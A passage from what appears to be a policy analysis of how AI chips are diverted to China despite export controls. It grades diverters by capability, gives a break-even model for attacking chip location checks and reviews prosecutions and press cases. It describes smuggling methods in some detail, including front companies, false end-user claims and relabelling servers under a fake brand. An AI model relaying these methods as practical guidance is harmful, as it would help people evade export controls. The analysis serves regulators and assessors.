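The ranges overlap because the tiers overlap. A large network may be able to spend more on an attack than a young AI company, and a funded buyer may hire a network to do its purchasing. RAND tells readers to choose the category that "best fits" an operation and adjust for the differences. For chips, the assessor should record the five attributes alongside the label. For example, a network with an insider who can copy keys from a manufacturer's database needs no laboratory, which the label "OC3" alone would not show.

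The OC step is least reliable for the funded buyer, whose budget may fall between OC4 and OC5 and who lacks a state's powers. For a state programme, the step depends on the state's priorities. A leading state could run an OC5 operation against a location check, but it may have better uses for such a rare effort.

Each attribute is graded separately because a diverter can be strong in one and weak in another. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* describes a precedent, a 2024 scheme by Rose and colleagues that distinguishes individuals from groups and rates their abilities separately in AI research, model training, model customisation and biology.

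### When an attack pays

A location check that determined diverters can evade may still be worth having. Avellar and Grunewald argue that a verification method is useful as long as it makes evasion more costly. How costly evasion has to be depends on what the diverter stands to gain.

Suppose a diverter wants to fool the check on *n* chips. Each brings a gain *g*, the extra money the diverter makes because the chip passes. The attack has a one-off cost *F* and a per-chip cost *c*. The diverter has a chance *p* of being caught and would then lose *L*. The attack pays when

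*n* × *g* > *F* + *n* × *c* + *p* × *L*

If *g* is larger than *c*, moving the per-chip terms to one side gives the smallest operation for which the attack pays:

*n* > (*F* + *p* × *L*) / (*g* − *c*)

If *c* is as large as *g*, the attack loses money at any volume.

As an illustration, if a diverter gains $10,000 per chip and pays $500 per chip plus a one-off $1 million, each chip nets $9,500 before the one-off cost. A diverter who doesn't expect to be punished then breaks even at 1,000,000 / 9,500, or about 105 chips. A 20% chance of losing $10 million adds an expected legal loss of $2 million, which raises break-even to 3,000,000 / 9,500, or about 316 chips.

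The effect of a change depends on which figure moves:

| Case | Break-even without legal loss | Break-even with $2 million expected legal loss |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 105 chips | 316 chips |
| One-off cost rises to $10 million | 1,053 | 1,263 |
| Per-chip cost rises to $5,000 | 200 | 600 |
| Gain per chip falls to $5,000 | 222 | 667 |
| Attacker already has the tools, so the one-off cost is zero | 1 | 211 |
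| Per-chip cost reaches $10,000 | Never | Never |

The row for ready-made tools fits many state programmes because, as RAND cautions, states have often already paid for their tools. A regulator who priced the whole attack at $1 million could conclude that no state would bother attacking 50 chips, when doing so might cost the state only $25,000.

Small sellers can share the one-off cost of an attack. One server with eight chips contributes 8 × $9,500 = $76,000, far too little to pay for a $1 million attack, but fourteen sellers with one server each could cover it. They wouldn't need to know each other if somebody developed the attack and sold it as a service. The assessor should therefore count every chip the same attack might work on, especially if a software script can carry it out.

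The expected legal loss is fixed in this example, but in practice the chance of being caught and the punishment may both increase with volume. If each chip added $6,000 to the expected loss, in place of the fixed $2 million, break-even would be 1,000,000 / 3,500, or about 286 chips. At $9,500 per chip, the attack would never break even. A penalty that grows with the number of chips can therefore deter large operations as well as the small ones that a fixed penalty mainly deters.

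The idea that punishment can make up for imperfect security is well established in cryptography. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Aumann and Lindell's "covert adversary" model to AI agreements between states. In that model, an attacker wants to cheat without being noticed, and the deterrent is the likelihood of detection multiplied by the severity of the consequences. This suits a company that sells abroad and has a reputation to lose, but works less well for a front company whose owners plan to close it soon.

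The formula also assumes that people would treat a 20% chance of losing $10 million the same as a certain loss of $2 million. Many wouldn't, particularly if the loss includes years in prison. An assessor can allow for this by multiplying the expected loss by two or three for a cautious seller and by less than one for a reckless one, but the multiplier is a guess.

The gain from an attack is also easy to overestimate. It includes only the profit the diverter would lose if the chip failed a location check, not the price of the chip, which the diverter had to buy, or any profit that would survive a failed check. A seller who has already been paid may not care whether the chip later stops responding. That seller's gain could be close to zero, and the cheapest option is to disappear. A buyer who needs the chip for four years has more reason to pay for the attack.

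### How to read the evidence on diverters

Most of what outsiders know about diverters comes from prosecutions and the press. An indictment contains prosecutors' allegations, some of which a court may later reject. The charges against the three men affiliated with Super Micro, for example, remain allegations until a conviction or plea. A guilty plea is stronger evidence, but only for the facts the defendant admits. The number of chips in a conspiracy charge may exceed the number diverted, because the charge can cover orders that never shipped.

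Detected cases aren't a fair sample of all cases. The most advanced schemes are probably the most likely to go undetected, as with the state cyberattacks that RAND's experts described. For example, if investigators detected half of all amateur schemes and a tenth of professional ones, 20 known amateur cases and five known professional ones would mean 40 amateur and 50 professional schemes in total. Nobody knows the detection rates for chip diversion, so case counts can't show which tier is most common.

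The same problem affects claims that diversion is small. Ansari quotes the researcher Belfield, who says most assessments find some diversion but consider it "relatively small and insignificant". That may be true, but the conclusion is based on the diversion that somebody noticed.

Press estimates of the total number of diverted chips often rest on unnamed sources. Traders may exaggerate their stock, and officials may favour a figure that supports the policy they want. Three outlets that report the same number may share one source. It is safer to treat such an estimate as a range, and to check whether it counts only chips that crossed a border or also chips that a restricted company rented abroad.

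Past cases are also a poor guide to diverters' technical ability. Diverters planned their schemes around paperwork and human inspectors because nobody required a timed location check, so a network that never hired an engineer may not have needed one yet.

### Grading a case

Suppose an indictment alleges that a trading company bought 40 eight-chip servers through two front companies, with help from a warehouse manager. An assessor could grade it like this:

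1. Identify the operation, including the final buyer if there is evidence of who paid.
2. Record the five attributes as ranges, and mark each one as proven or admitted, alleged, reported or guessed.
3. Choose the closest tier, and note any attribute that doesn't fit it.
4. Calculate break-even for the check under consideration, using the low and high ends of each range.

Judging by the indictment alone, this is an organised network with 320 chips. The manager counts as insider help but probably can't access any keys. With the illustrative costs above and the $2 million expected legal loss, an attack on the location check would make a profit of $40,000 (320 × $9,500 − $3 million). If the court accepts only 30 of the 40 servers, the same attack would lose $720,000.

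The final buyer could change the result far more. If that buyer is an AI company with another 2,000 diverted chips that need the same attack, the profit rises to about $19 million and the legal loss stays the same. The assessor should then grade the case as a funded buyer, even if only traders are on trial.

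## Individual couriers and online resellers

Much of the public evidence about small sellers is press reporting from 2024, which describes market stalls, online listings and travellers carrying a few chips in their luggage. This reporting is dated because the trade has since moved on to newer chips. Court cases from August 2025 onwards also involve small export firms and brokers, but the court record is short. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports an official count from November 2026 of 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration. Five of the 17 are probably the defendants in the two cases below.

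### A student with six chips

In autumn 2023, a 26-year-old Chinese student carried six Nvidia A100s, the generation before Hopper, from Singapore to China among his belongings. The Wall Street Journal published his story in July 2024, and other outlets retold it with small differences. According to Semafor, he received $600 for the trip. PCMag's *Nvidia AI GPUs Are Flowing Into China Through Underground Network* gives the same rate, about $100 a chip. Shilov, in *Underground network smuggles Nvidia's AI GPUs into China despite US sanctions*, says the student declared each card to customs at $100. Both accounts may be true. If the chips were worth $20,000 each, his pay was 0.5% of their value.

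Each card was about the size of a handheld games console, and no customs officer stopped the student. Shilov says this was because Singapore had little interest in policing the trade, while China wanted both the technology and the import duty. The student said he would do it again, partly because he felt he had helped his country.

The courier couldn't have defeated a location check and didn't need to, because his part ended when he handed over the cards. Someone else hired him, possibly for a much larger operation.

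### Market stalls and online listings

The same investigation found more than 70 distributors openly advertising restricted Nvidia chips online. Many claimed to receive dozens of chips a month and promised delivery within weeks. Some offered whole eight-chip servers for around $300,000, or about $37,500 a chip. According to Semafor, the quantities were too small for a tech giant but could suit a startup or a smaller research institution.

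An advertisement is weak evidence of a seller's means, because it doesn't show that the seller has any stock. Several sellers may have been offering the same crate, and most of those the Journal contacted took preorders, so they could wait for a customer before looking for chips.

Vendors in Shenzhen's electronics market made larger claims to the New York Times in 2024. According to GZERO Media's *How China smuggles sought-after chips*, some spoke of hundreds or thousands of banned chips, and one said he had arranged a $103 million shipment. At $300,000 a server, that would be about 343 servers and 2,750 chips. He may have been boasting, but if he was telling the truth, his stall was part of an operation much larger than a small seller's.

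The market grew quickly after late 2023. A Washington think tank judged smuggled volumes relatively low in late 2023, but reporters found widespread smuggling the following year, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. WorldECR (2025), a trade journal on export controls, reports that by March 2025 traders were selling Blackwell systems, some with delivery promised in six weeks. In July 2025 a server with eight of the newer B200 chips cost more than 3 million yuan in China, roughly $420,000, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025).

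### ALX Solutions

ALX Solutions, a company in El Monte, California, is about as large as operations in this group get. In August 2025 federal prosecutors charged Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, both 28, with exporting AI chips to China through the firm without licences between October 2022 and July 2025. According to the allegations in the Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*, the company started shortly after the Commerce Department began to require licences for these chips, and it sent at least 21 shipments to freight forwarders and shipping companies in Singapore and Malaysia. A false label on one shipment in December 2024 allegedly hid the fact that the GPUs inside needed a licence for China. The shipments included H100s, according to court documents cited in the BBC's *Chinese nationals charged with exporting Nvidia AI chips to China*.

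The defendants hid the scheme poorly. None of the supposed recipients paid ALX, and its money came from companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024. Anyone who compared the shipping papers with the bank records would have seen the mismatch. Agents who searched the office also found messages on the defendants' phones about sending controlled chips to China through Malaysia.

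Prosecutors valued ALX's goods at tens of millions of dollars, which is too much for a tier that covers 1 to 100 chips. At $30,000 per H100, $20 million would buy about 670 chips, or 32 per shipment, and more if some were cheaper models. ALX belongs with the organised networks by volume, but in other respects it looks like a small seller. Two people ran one company, and prosecutors mentioned neither front companies nor engineers in the charges.

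ALX may still have sold enough chips to profit from defeating a location check. At the illustrative costs used earlier, with an expected legal loss of $2 million, an attack broke even at 316 chips, and ALX may have sold twice that many. If its customers refused to pay for chips that failed the check, a firm like this might well buy a ready-made tool to defeat it.

The number of people in a firm doesn't determine its tier either. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports charges against the owner of another San Gabriel Valley computer firm over hardware worth more than ten times the minimum for ALX.

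### Three brokers and a $62 million order

In March 2026 prosecutors accused three brokers of trying to obtain far more hardware than a small seller normally handles. According to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, Tommy Shad English ran a technology distributor in Georgia, Matthew Kelly ran a New York consultancy, and Stanley Yi Zheng had a Hong Kong company that supposedly sold fitness electronics.

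According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, the three began planning shipments to China through Thailand in about May 2023. That October, English ordered 750 servers, 600 of which contained controlled chips, for about $170 million in the name of a Thai company. He certified that the servers were not going to China, and in January 2024 he paid more than $20 million towards them. The $62 million figure comes from a December 2023 purchase order for 232 servers, totaling $61,788,560, that CRN found in the court papers. This may have been part of the October order or a smaller replacement for it.

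The deal began to fail when, as a compliance review approached, English asked the server company (probably Super Micro, according to CRN) to copy Zheng and Kelly on the emails. The company replied that Zheng's firm was in China and that it was "odd" to see nobody from the Thai buyer on the thread. The chip manufacturer then tried to verify the Thai end user and could not. In early 2024 an anonymous tipster also sent BIS screenshots of the group's emails. The server company refunded the money.

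In April 2024 English went back to the same supplier with a second Thai company and asked for 500 servers, but that deal failed too. (CRN reports the request as 500 chips, which is an eighth of the number in 500 servers if each held eight.)

The group's messages don't suggest much skill. When Kelly pointed out that the supplier wanted details of English's company, customers and revenue, English replied that he had faked them weeks earlier. In another message, English asked for written assurance that nothing illegal was happening. Kelly later drafted a pitch to new partners that mentioned customers in China, and Zheng told him to delete those lines, adding that nobody could use talk as evidence. Border agents took Kelly's phone at Newark airport in February 2026 and found the group chat. These are accusations, and Gerut (2026) reported in May, in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and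 U.S. tech are being smuggled*, that prosecutors had until June to decide on formal charges.

An assessor who looked only at the order would greatly overestimate these brokers. The 232 servers would have held 1,856 chips, enough for an organised network or a funded buyer, but the brokers moved none, and routine checks stopped them twice. Because an order shows only what somebody hoped to buy, it is better to record chips ordered and chips delivered as separate figures. Nvidia told CRN that the complaint shows its due diligence works well. It did work here, but against brokers careless enough to copy their Hong Kong partner into the compliance emails.

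The Justice Department doesn't say who provided the $20 million, but a small distributor is unlikely to have had that much to spare. If it came from a Chinese AI company, the buyer had money but used inept agents, and it could have hired better ones after the second failure.

### How small lots become a cluster

A single chip is of little use for training a large model, so buyers have to combine them. Some accelerators are cards that fit a standard slot in an ordinary server, and six of those would nearly fill a machine with eight slots. Others are modules that sit on a baseboard, a circuit board that connects up to eight GPUs, and buyers would rather get these as a whole board. The Wire China describes a larger operation that bought 60 H100 baseboards from Lenovo in October 2024 for $10.8 million, or $180,000 each. The purchase included up to 480 chips.

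There is little direct evidence that buyers build clusters from courier-sized lots, but the number of trips and the courier pay don't rule it out. At six chips a trip, 1,000 chips would take 167 trips and cost about $100,000 in courier pay at the student's rate. Finding enough couriers would be harder, and each extra trip is another chance for a customs officer to open the suitcase. The online sellers could supply more, about 2,500 chips a month if all 70 delivered three dozen each, although that assumes every seller's claim is true.

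Nvidia says such projects don't work. Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* quotes its spokesman John Rizzo, who said data centres are so large and complex that smuggling is "extremely difficult and risky". He is probably right about clusters of many thousands of chips, where one faulty part can hold up a whole training run, but a startup with 64 chips has a much easier job. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in making diversion sound futile.

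Pooling also gives the buyer far more reason than any single seller to pay for an attack on a location check.

### Repairs without Nvidia

Nvidia cannot legally repair or replace restricted chips in China. In other countries it usually replaces a defective GPU under warranty, which normally lasts three years. According to a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg, around a dozen small Chinese firms were repairing restricted chips by July 2025. This work, mostly on H100s and A100s, is legal in China.

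One Shenzhen firm had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years before it turned to AI chips in late 2024. It now handled up to 500 a month, at $1,400 to $2,800 each, and had a test room for 256 servers where it could imitate a customer's data centre. A second firm said it could repair up to 200 a month for about 10% of each GPU's original price. The services ranged from software tests and fan replacements to circuit board and memory repairs.

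Using restricted products without approved support seems affordable at the repairers' prices, although an Nvidia spokesperson called it "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". The first firm charges 5% to 9% of the price of a $30,000 chip, so one repair during a chip's life would add little to a buyer's costs. Lost time may cost more than the repair, and a buyer with no warranty loses the price of any chip that can't be repaired.

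The two firms together could repair 8,400 chips a year. Industry sources told the reporters that a GPU generally runs for two to five years before it needs repair, which would imply that these two firms alone serve a pool of 17,000 to 42,000 chips in use. That range is very uncertain. The American supercomputing centre mentioned earlier replaced only 0.45% of its GPUs a year, and at that rate 8,400 repairs would imply nearly 1.9 million chips, which is hard to believe. Chips in China may fail much more often because some have run around the clock for years, or many of the repairs may be minor. Some of the A100s were also never diverted, because Nvidia sold them for more than two years before the 2022 ban.

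Small sellers and their customers can hire repair shops for some skilled hardware work. Extracting an attestation key from inside a chip is much harder than replacing memory on a circuit board, so hiring a repair shop is not equivalent to having access to a laboratory. A shop that learned to run someone else's attack could offer it as another service, though there is no public sign that any has.

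### Grading the tier

| Attribute | Student, 2023 (reported) | ALX Solutions (alleged) | Three brokers (alleged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money for an attack | Almost none | Possibly more than $10,000 (guess) | Probably little of their own; source of the $20 million unknown |
| Laboratory access | None | No sign of any | No sign of any |
| Insider help | No sign of any | No sign of any | None; the supplier's staff raised objections |
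| Chips | 6 | Probably several hundred in under three years | None delivered; roughly 1,900 to 4,800 sought in the first deal |
| Loss if caught | Small, since US authorities could hardly reach him | Severe: up to 20 years in prison | Severe: US authorities arrested Zheng, and the other two surrendered |

None of them shows technical ability above OC2, and the student barely reaches OC1. How much they stood to lose depended mostly on where they were. ALX and the brokers both had a great deal to lose, but ALX made 21 shipments and the brokers carried on after a failed compliance review. Zheng's remark about evidence suggests that at least some of these people misjudged the risk rather than accepted it.

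A case probably belongs in this tier if most of these signs are present:

- The same one or two people find the customer, sign the papers and book the freight.
- The false story fails as soon as somebody checks the end user or the bank records.
- Nobody involved has a technical role, and the seller's part ends at delivery.

Even then the buyer may belong in a higher tier, which is easy to miss when sellers are prosecuted separately. Suppose six sellers each send 40 chips to the same data centre. Each seller is well below the 105 chips at which the illustrative attack breaks even without legal loss, but the buyer has 240. Buyers' records can show totals that no single seller's case would. Tom's Hardware, for example, reports on invoices for 308 servers that one Chinese firm sold to a Shenzhen subsidiary in May and June 2025, with no indication of where the seller got them. An assessor with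 several small cases should therefore compare the payers and delivery addresses before grading any of them.

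## Organised networks that use front companies

The ALX partners and the three brokers did most of the work themselves. An organised network divides the work among more people and uses front companies, so the supplier deals with a firm that looks unconnected to the real buyer. Three American prosecutions and one in Singapore give a fairly detailed picture of what such networks can do, and some evidence on whether any of them had laboratory skills or all relied on false papers, freight and suppliers' trust.

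### Janford Realtor

According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li controlled Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, and used it as a front to buy chips. Despite its name, the company never took part in a property deal. Prosecutors charged both men in November 2025, along with Jing Chen, who was in the United States on a student visa, and Brian Raymond, who owned an electronics company in Alabama.

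Ho, Li and Chen allegedly looked for customers in China, then placed orders through Janford and a second American company that Fortune (2025) does not name. Raymond supplied chips. Tom's Hardware identifies his firm as Bitworks, an AI hardware distributor, and reports that it bought the goods legally before selling them to Janford. Prosecutors describe Raymond as a supplier and charged him with 12 counts, compared with 18 for Ho, so Tom's Hardware's description of him as the operation's leader is doubtful.

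The alleged scheme consisted of four exports through Malaysia and Thailand, supported by fake contracts and false statements about where the chips were going. Two of the exports took 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the other two, which involved ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and 50 separate H200s. Some press reports say the H200s reached China, but prosecutors want the court to confiscate 50 H200s that they say the group only intended to export. The Justice Department did not explain in its announcement how investigators found the group.

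The group received more than $3.89 million by wire from China, and Maruccia reports that Janford paid Raymond $2 million. If all the money from China was for the 400 A100s, each chip sold for about $9,700. The earlier break-even example assumed a gain of $10,000 per chip, which is more than Janford's customers seem to have paid for a chip. With a gain of $2,000 per chip and the same attack costs, a diverter who expected no punishment would break even at 667 chips. Janford delivered 400, so it probably had little reason to pay to defeat a location check on chips this old.

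### Operation Gatekeeper

The evidence from Operation Gatekeeper, a US investigation announced in December 2025, is stronger because one member of the network, Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty together with his company, Hao Global. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* says that Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for them.

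The Wire China reconstructed the purchases from court documents. Hsu agreed to buy more than 7,000 chips from Lenovo, and Chinese companies paid Hao Global through intermediaries in Thailand, Singapore, Malaysia, China and Taiwan. His first order was the 60 baseboards mentioned in the last section. He told Lenovo's compliance staff that the user was in the United States, though the buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A logistics firm collected the boards in North Carolina, drove them to New York and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong.

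Hsu's next customer was Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company that appears to belong to a larger firm in Shenzhen. In January 2025 Fortune Global wired him $1.5 million, and two days later he paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on 300 baseboards. The order was worth $55.6 million and included 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s. This time Hsu named a Thai AI company as the user. BIS agents detained the first 32 boards in Atlanta in February.

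The network then switched to sending chips to warehouses around New York. Fanyue Gong, a former IBM engineer whose company provided IT services to internet cafes and karaoke businesses, allegedly directed the workers there through a group chat with 20 to 30 members. The workers covered Nvidia's name and barcodes with labels for a made-up brand, "SANDKYAN". The export papers described the goods as adapters, and the shipments went to Canada, probably on their way to China. Investigators found five deliveries that passed through the warehouses this way.

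In early May 2025 somebody told investigators about pallets of GPUs in a New Jersey warehouse. An undercover agent visited two days later, and agents then quietly removed the chips, which the network apparently thought had been stolen. On 20 May a person affiliated with Fortune Global offered the undercover agent $1 million to return them, provided a team could inspect them first. Benlin Yuan, co-chief executive of a Virginia firm that installs data centres, allegedly assembled the team, which included at least four of his own employees. On 27 May they opened the boxes and compared the contents with photographs while agents watched on surveillance cameras. An affiliate of the network paid the $1 million into a government-controlled account. When the smugglers came back with three lorries, agents detained the goods. Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty.

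The $160 million figure is a better measure of what the network wanted than of what it delivered. The two Lenovo orders described in detail come to at most 2,880 chips and $66.4 million, about 41% of the total by both number and value. Only the first order, with up to 480 chips, clearly reached Hong Kong. An unknown number of chips also went to Canada.

The network may also have extended beyond Hsu. A vendor in Massachusetts sent two lots of chips to the New Jersey warehouse, and the Justice Department's *Criminal Complaint* (2025) against Gong dates the offences from November 2023, eleven months before Hsu's first order. The warehouses could have served other sellers before Hsu, though the date alone doesn't prove it.

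### Earthmade Computer

The Earthmade Computer case involved more money than the other two American cases, but less is public about how the alleged scheme worked. Federal agents arrested the company's owner, Greg Lui, on 1 October 2026, two days after a grand jury approved the charges. In the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), prosecutors accuse him of using false paperwork and third countries to get more than $300 million of servers into China. No court has tested the charges.

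Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, dates the scheme to 2023 and 2024. Lui and his unnamed partners allegedly told suppliers that the servers were for users in Malaysia and Singapore, where exports of this hardware didn't need a licence. Freight companies then sent them on to China. The money came from two Malaysian shipping companies, which paid Earthmade more than $176 million between January and October 2024. That should look odd to a bank, because shipping companies don't normally pay for the goods they move.

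The best-documented transaction is an order for 27 servers with H100s, worth about $7.6 million. According to the Los Angeles Times, a packing list showed that they went from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, one of Lui's alleged partners emailed a Malaysian government official that all 27 had gone to China. It is unclear why the partner told an official this in writing. The official may have asked, or the partner may have seen little risk from the Malaysian authorities.

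The 27 servers cost about $281,000 each. At that price, $300 million would buy roughly 1,070 servers, or about 8,500 chips if each server held eight. The estimate is rough because some of the chips were A100s, which would have been cheaper, and prosecutors may have valued the servers at Lui's selling price.

The authorities also did not explain publicly what first led them to Lui. They cite bank records, emails and shipping papers as evidence. An FBI official said the Chinese government was the customer. If prosecutors can prove that, this would be more than a traders' scheme.

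### The Singapore server case

The Singapore prosecution concerns fraud against the companies that sold the servers. Police and customs officers arrested nine people in February 2025 after an anonymous tip-off, and prosecutors initially charged three of them. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case* describes new charges in July 2026 against three companies in the Aperia Group and a fourth firm, Luxuriate Your Life. Aperia's chief executive Alan Wei, finance chief Jenny Lim and head of sales Aaron Woon allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would use the servers itself. Li Ming, who controlled Luxuriate Your Life, allegedly posed as an employee and told Super Micro that the firm would keep the servers and lease them out.

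On 13 November 2026 prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, an officer of two other companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial. CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* reports that these companies acquired 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, an average of about 22 per transaction. Aperia had allegedly promised to use the servers itself. Prosecutors have now charged five people and six companies. Shi's case returns to court on 4 January 2027.

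The servers went on to Malaysia, but the authorities have not publicly established where they ended up. Reuters' *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud* quotes the home affairs minister as saying that the servers may contain Nvidia chips and that Malaysia may not have been their final destination. The case therefore involves an alleged lie about the end user, but diversion to China is only suspected.

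The number of controlled chips is also uncertain. Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* values the 917 servers at more than $100 million and notes that the authorities don't claim all of them held Nvidia chips. If the value is close to $100 million, the average was about $109,000 a server, well under half of what Earthmade paid for its H100 machines, so many of the servers may have held fewer or cheaper processors. Even with eight chips in every server, the total couldn't exceed 7,336.

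Wei allegedly put more than S$38 million (roughly US$29 million) of criminal gains into a house. His lawyers told The Straits Times that he and the Aperia companies will contest all the charges, and that the transactions involved compliance with several countries' rules.

### How the networks divide the work

The Gatekeeper case shows most clearly how the work was divided. Hsu provided a company from which Lenovo would accept orders. Fortune Global brought money and demand, Gong ran the relabelling and Yuan found the inspectors. The warehouse workers only needed to know where to go and what to cover up. Nobody had to be good at every job, so the network could recruit people with ordinary skills.

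The company that places the order needs a believable story more than capital. Fortune Global's $1.5 million covered the whole deposit on the $55.6 million order, about 2.7% of the order's value, before Hsu had to find more money. Janford and Hao Global were little more than names for placing orders, but Earthmade and Bitworks were working technology businesses. A supplier would find working businesses much harder to screen out, because a computer company that orders servers looks normal. Erich Grunewald, of the think tank IAPS, told The Wire China that he understands many smugglers to be opportunists, such as traders with a legitimate business who notice how profitable GPUs are.

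A divided network can keep operating after losing one part. After BIS stopped the Atlanta shipment in February 2025, the Gatekeeper group kept the same supplier and customer and added a new way to hide the goods. By early May it had pallets waiting in New Jersey. Closing Hao Global in February might have slowed the group, but Fortune Global could have looked for another company to place its orders.

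A larger group also has more people who might inform on it. If each of the 25 or so members of Gong's chat had a hypothetical 2% chance of telling the authorities, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 40% (1 − 0.98²⁵). A tip-off started the Singapore investigation, and information about the New Jersey warehouse led agents to the relabelled chips. A location check would give investigators information without relying on someone in the network to come forward.

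### Where the cases fall on the scale

The entries for money and laboratory access in this table are judgements based on the public record.

| | Janford Realtor | Operation Gatekeeper | Earthmade Computer | Singapore case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of evidence | Alleged | Hsu's part admitted, the rest alleged | Alleged | Alleged; Wei and the Aperia companies contest it |
| Route | US, Malaysia and Thailand, China | US, Singapore, Hong Kong; later US, Canada, probably China | US, Malaysia and Singapore, China | Singapore, Malaysia; final destination unclear |
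| Chips | 400 A100s delivered; 50 H200s and ten H100 supercomputers blocked | Up to 480 in the first delivery, plus an unknown number through Canada; about 7,000 sought | Roughly 8,500 (estimate from value) | 917 servers; number of controlled chips unknown |
| First known lead | Not disclosed | Not disclosed for Atlanta; information from a third party for New Jersey | Not disclosed | Anonymous tip-off |
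| Money available for an attack | Probably well under $1 million | At least $1 million, judging by the ransom | Probably several million dollars | Possibly over $10 million |
| Laboratory access | None shown | None shown | None shown | None shown |
| Insider help | Owner of a hardware distributor | Executive and staff of a data-centre installer | None shown | None shown at the suppliers |
| Loss if caught | Up to 20 years in prison per export violation | Up to 10 or 20 years, depending on the charge; customers in China out of reach | Severe for Lui; unclear for his partners abroad | Up to 10 years per money-laundering charge for Shi |
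| Closest tier | Organised network, at the small end | Organised network | Organised network, unusually large | Organised network |

All four networks fit the second tier, and the three larger ones are closest to OC3 on RAND's scale. Janford, with four defendants and modest sums, falls between OC2 and OC3. Earthmade's estimated volume exceeds the several thousand chips given earlier for this tier, but its alleged methods were the same as those of much smaller networks.

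The $1 million upper limit on this tier's budget now looks too low. Earthmade would have made $8.8 million if it kept 5% of the payments from the two shipping companies. Wei's alleged gains were 29 times the illustrative $1 million cost of an attack. None of these groups had a reason to pay for an attack, but a scheme that relies on organised networks being short of money would rest on a weak assumption.

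### Paper, stickers and no sign of a laboratory

The networks in these four cases used false end users, fake contracts, misleading customs descriptions and new labels. Workers in the Super Micro case reportedly used hair dryers to move serial-number stickers. No public evidence shows that anyone in the four cases extracted a key, changed a chip's firmware or used a semiconductor laboratory.

Some members had technical backgrounds. Gong was a former IBM engineer, Raymond's company sold AI hardware and Yuan's installed data centres. They could probably assemble and test a server, but extracting a secret from inside a chip is much more specialised. The network allegedly used Gong's services to organise stickers. The group had good reason to be careful before the $1 million payment, but even then the inspection involved opening boxes and looking at photographs.

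These cases don't rule out technical attacks by organised networks, because there was almost nothing technical to attack. The Edge Singapore reported that, after the Janford charges, Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican head of the House China committee, said the case showed the need for a law requiring location verification. No such law existed when any of these groups was shipping chips, so even a network able to mount technical attacks would have had little reason to do so.

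Four cases without a technical attack are therefore very weak evidence of what these networks could do if they had to. Suppose one network in ten could hire somebody to defeat a location check. With no check in place, all ten would use false papers and their case files would look the same, so reading four of those files should barely change the estimate of one in ten.

Court records also have gaps, because prosecutors describe what they need to prove a crime, and a false end-user statement is much easier to explain to a jury than a firmware attack.

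The cases are better evidence of the technical skills these networks would start with. Investigators had Gong's group chat, and they have cited bank records and emails against Lui. If either group had employed chip engineers or paid a laboratory, the charges might well have included some sign of it. Such a network would probably have to hire outsiders with those skills, which would take time and expose it to more people.

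Organising an attack might not take a network very long. In the Gatekeeper case, the network's side offered $1 million, gathered an inspection team and paid, all in about a week. The same sum would rent laboratory equipment for at least three months. Finding specialists willing to work in secret would be harder than finding the money. When this network faced an unfamiliar problem, it asked a friendly data-centre company for help. Buying a finished attack from somebody else looks more realistic for a network than developing one.

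The $1 million offer came from people on the customer's side of the Gatekeeper network who still wanted the chips. They would also have had more reason than a seller like Hsu to pay for an attack on a location check, and might have arranged the attack themselves.

Most of the tricks in these cases would not affect a timed check. A SANDKYAN sticker can mislead a customs officer, but it doesn't change the attestation key the chip uses to respond. A front company could still use false paperwork to get listed as the owner in a chip registry, and a registry that covered only exported chips would have no entry for Hsu's first order, because Lenovo thought the sale was domestic.

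The same networks could also avoid Nvidia's current tool, Fleet Intelligence, without new skills, because all the chips prosecutors name in the three American cases are A100s, H100s or H200s, which are too old for the tool's cryptographic proof of identity.

Better evidence may come once checks are in regular use. Agents who seize diverted chips could look for altered firmware, or for a chip's key that is also in use on another machine. They could also search bank records and messages for payments to hardware laboratories or sellers of ready-made tools. Until investigators have had the chance to find such signs, an assessor should record a network's laboratory access as "none shown" and not assume that it has none.

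## Insiders at chip sellers, server makers and data-centre operators

Routine checks on the buyer stopped the three brokers who ordered servers through Thai companies. A friend inside the supplier might have got them the servers. An insider can help a customer win an allocation when servers are scarce, and knows which paperwork the compliance team will accept. An insider may also have serial numbers and advance notice of inspections. Money doesn't buy these things directly, so one well-placed employee can change a diverter's grade more than several million dollars would.

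Many diverters work without an insider. Hsu got his first chips from Lenovo with a false story about an American user, and prosecutors have not described any insider at Earthmade's suppliers. But the largest American case so far allegedly began at a senior level within a server maker.

### The Super Micro case

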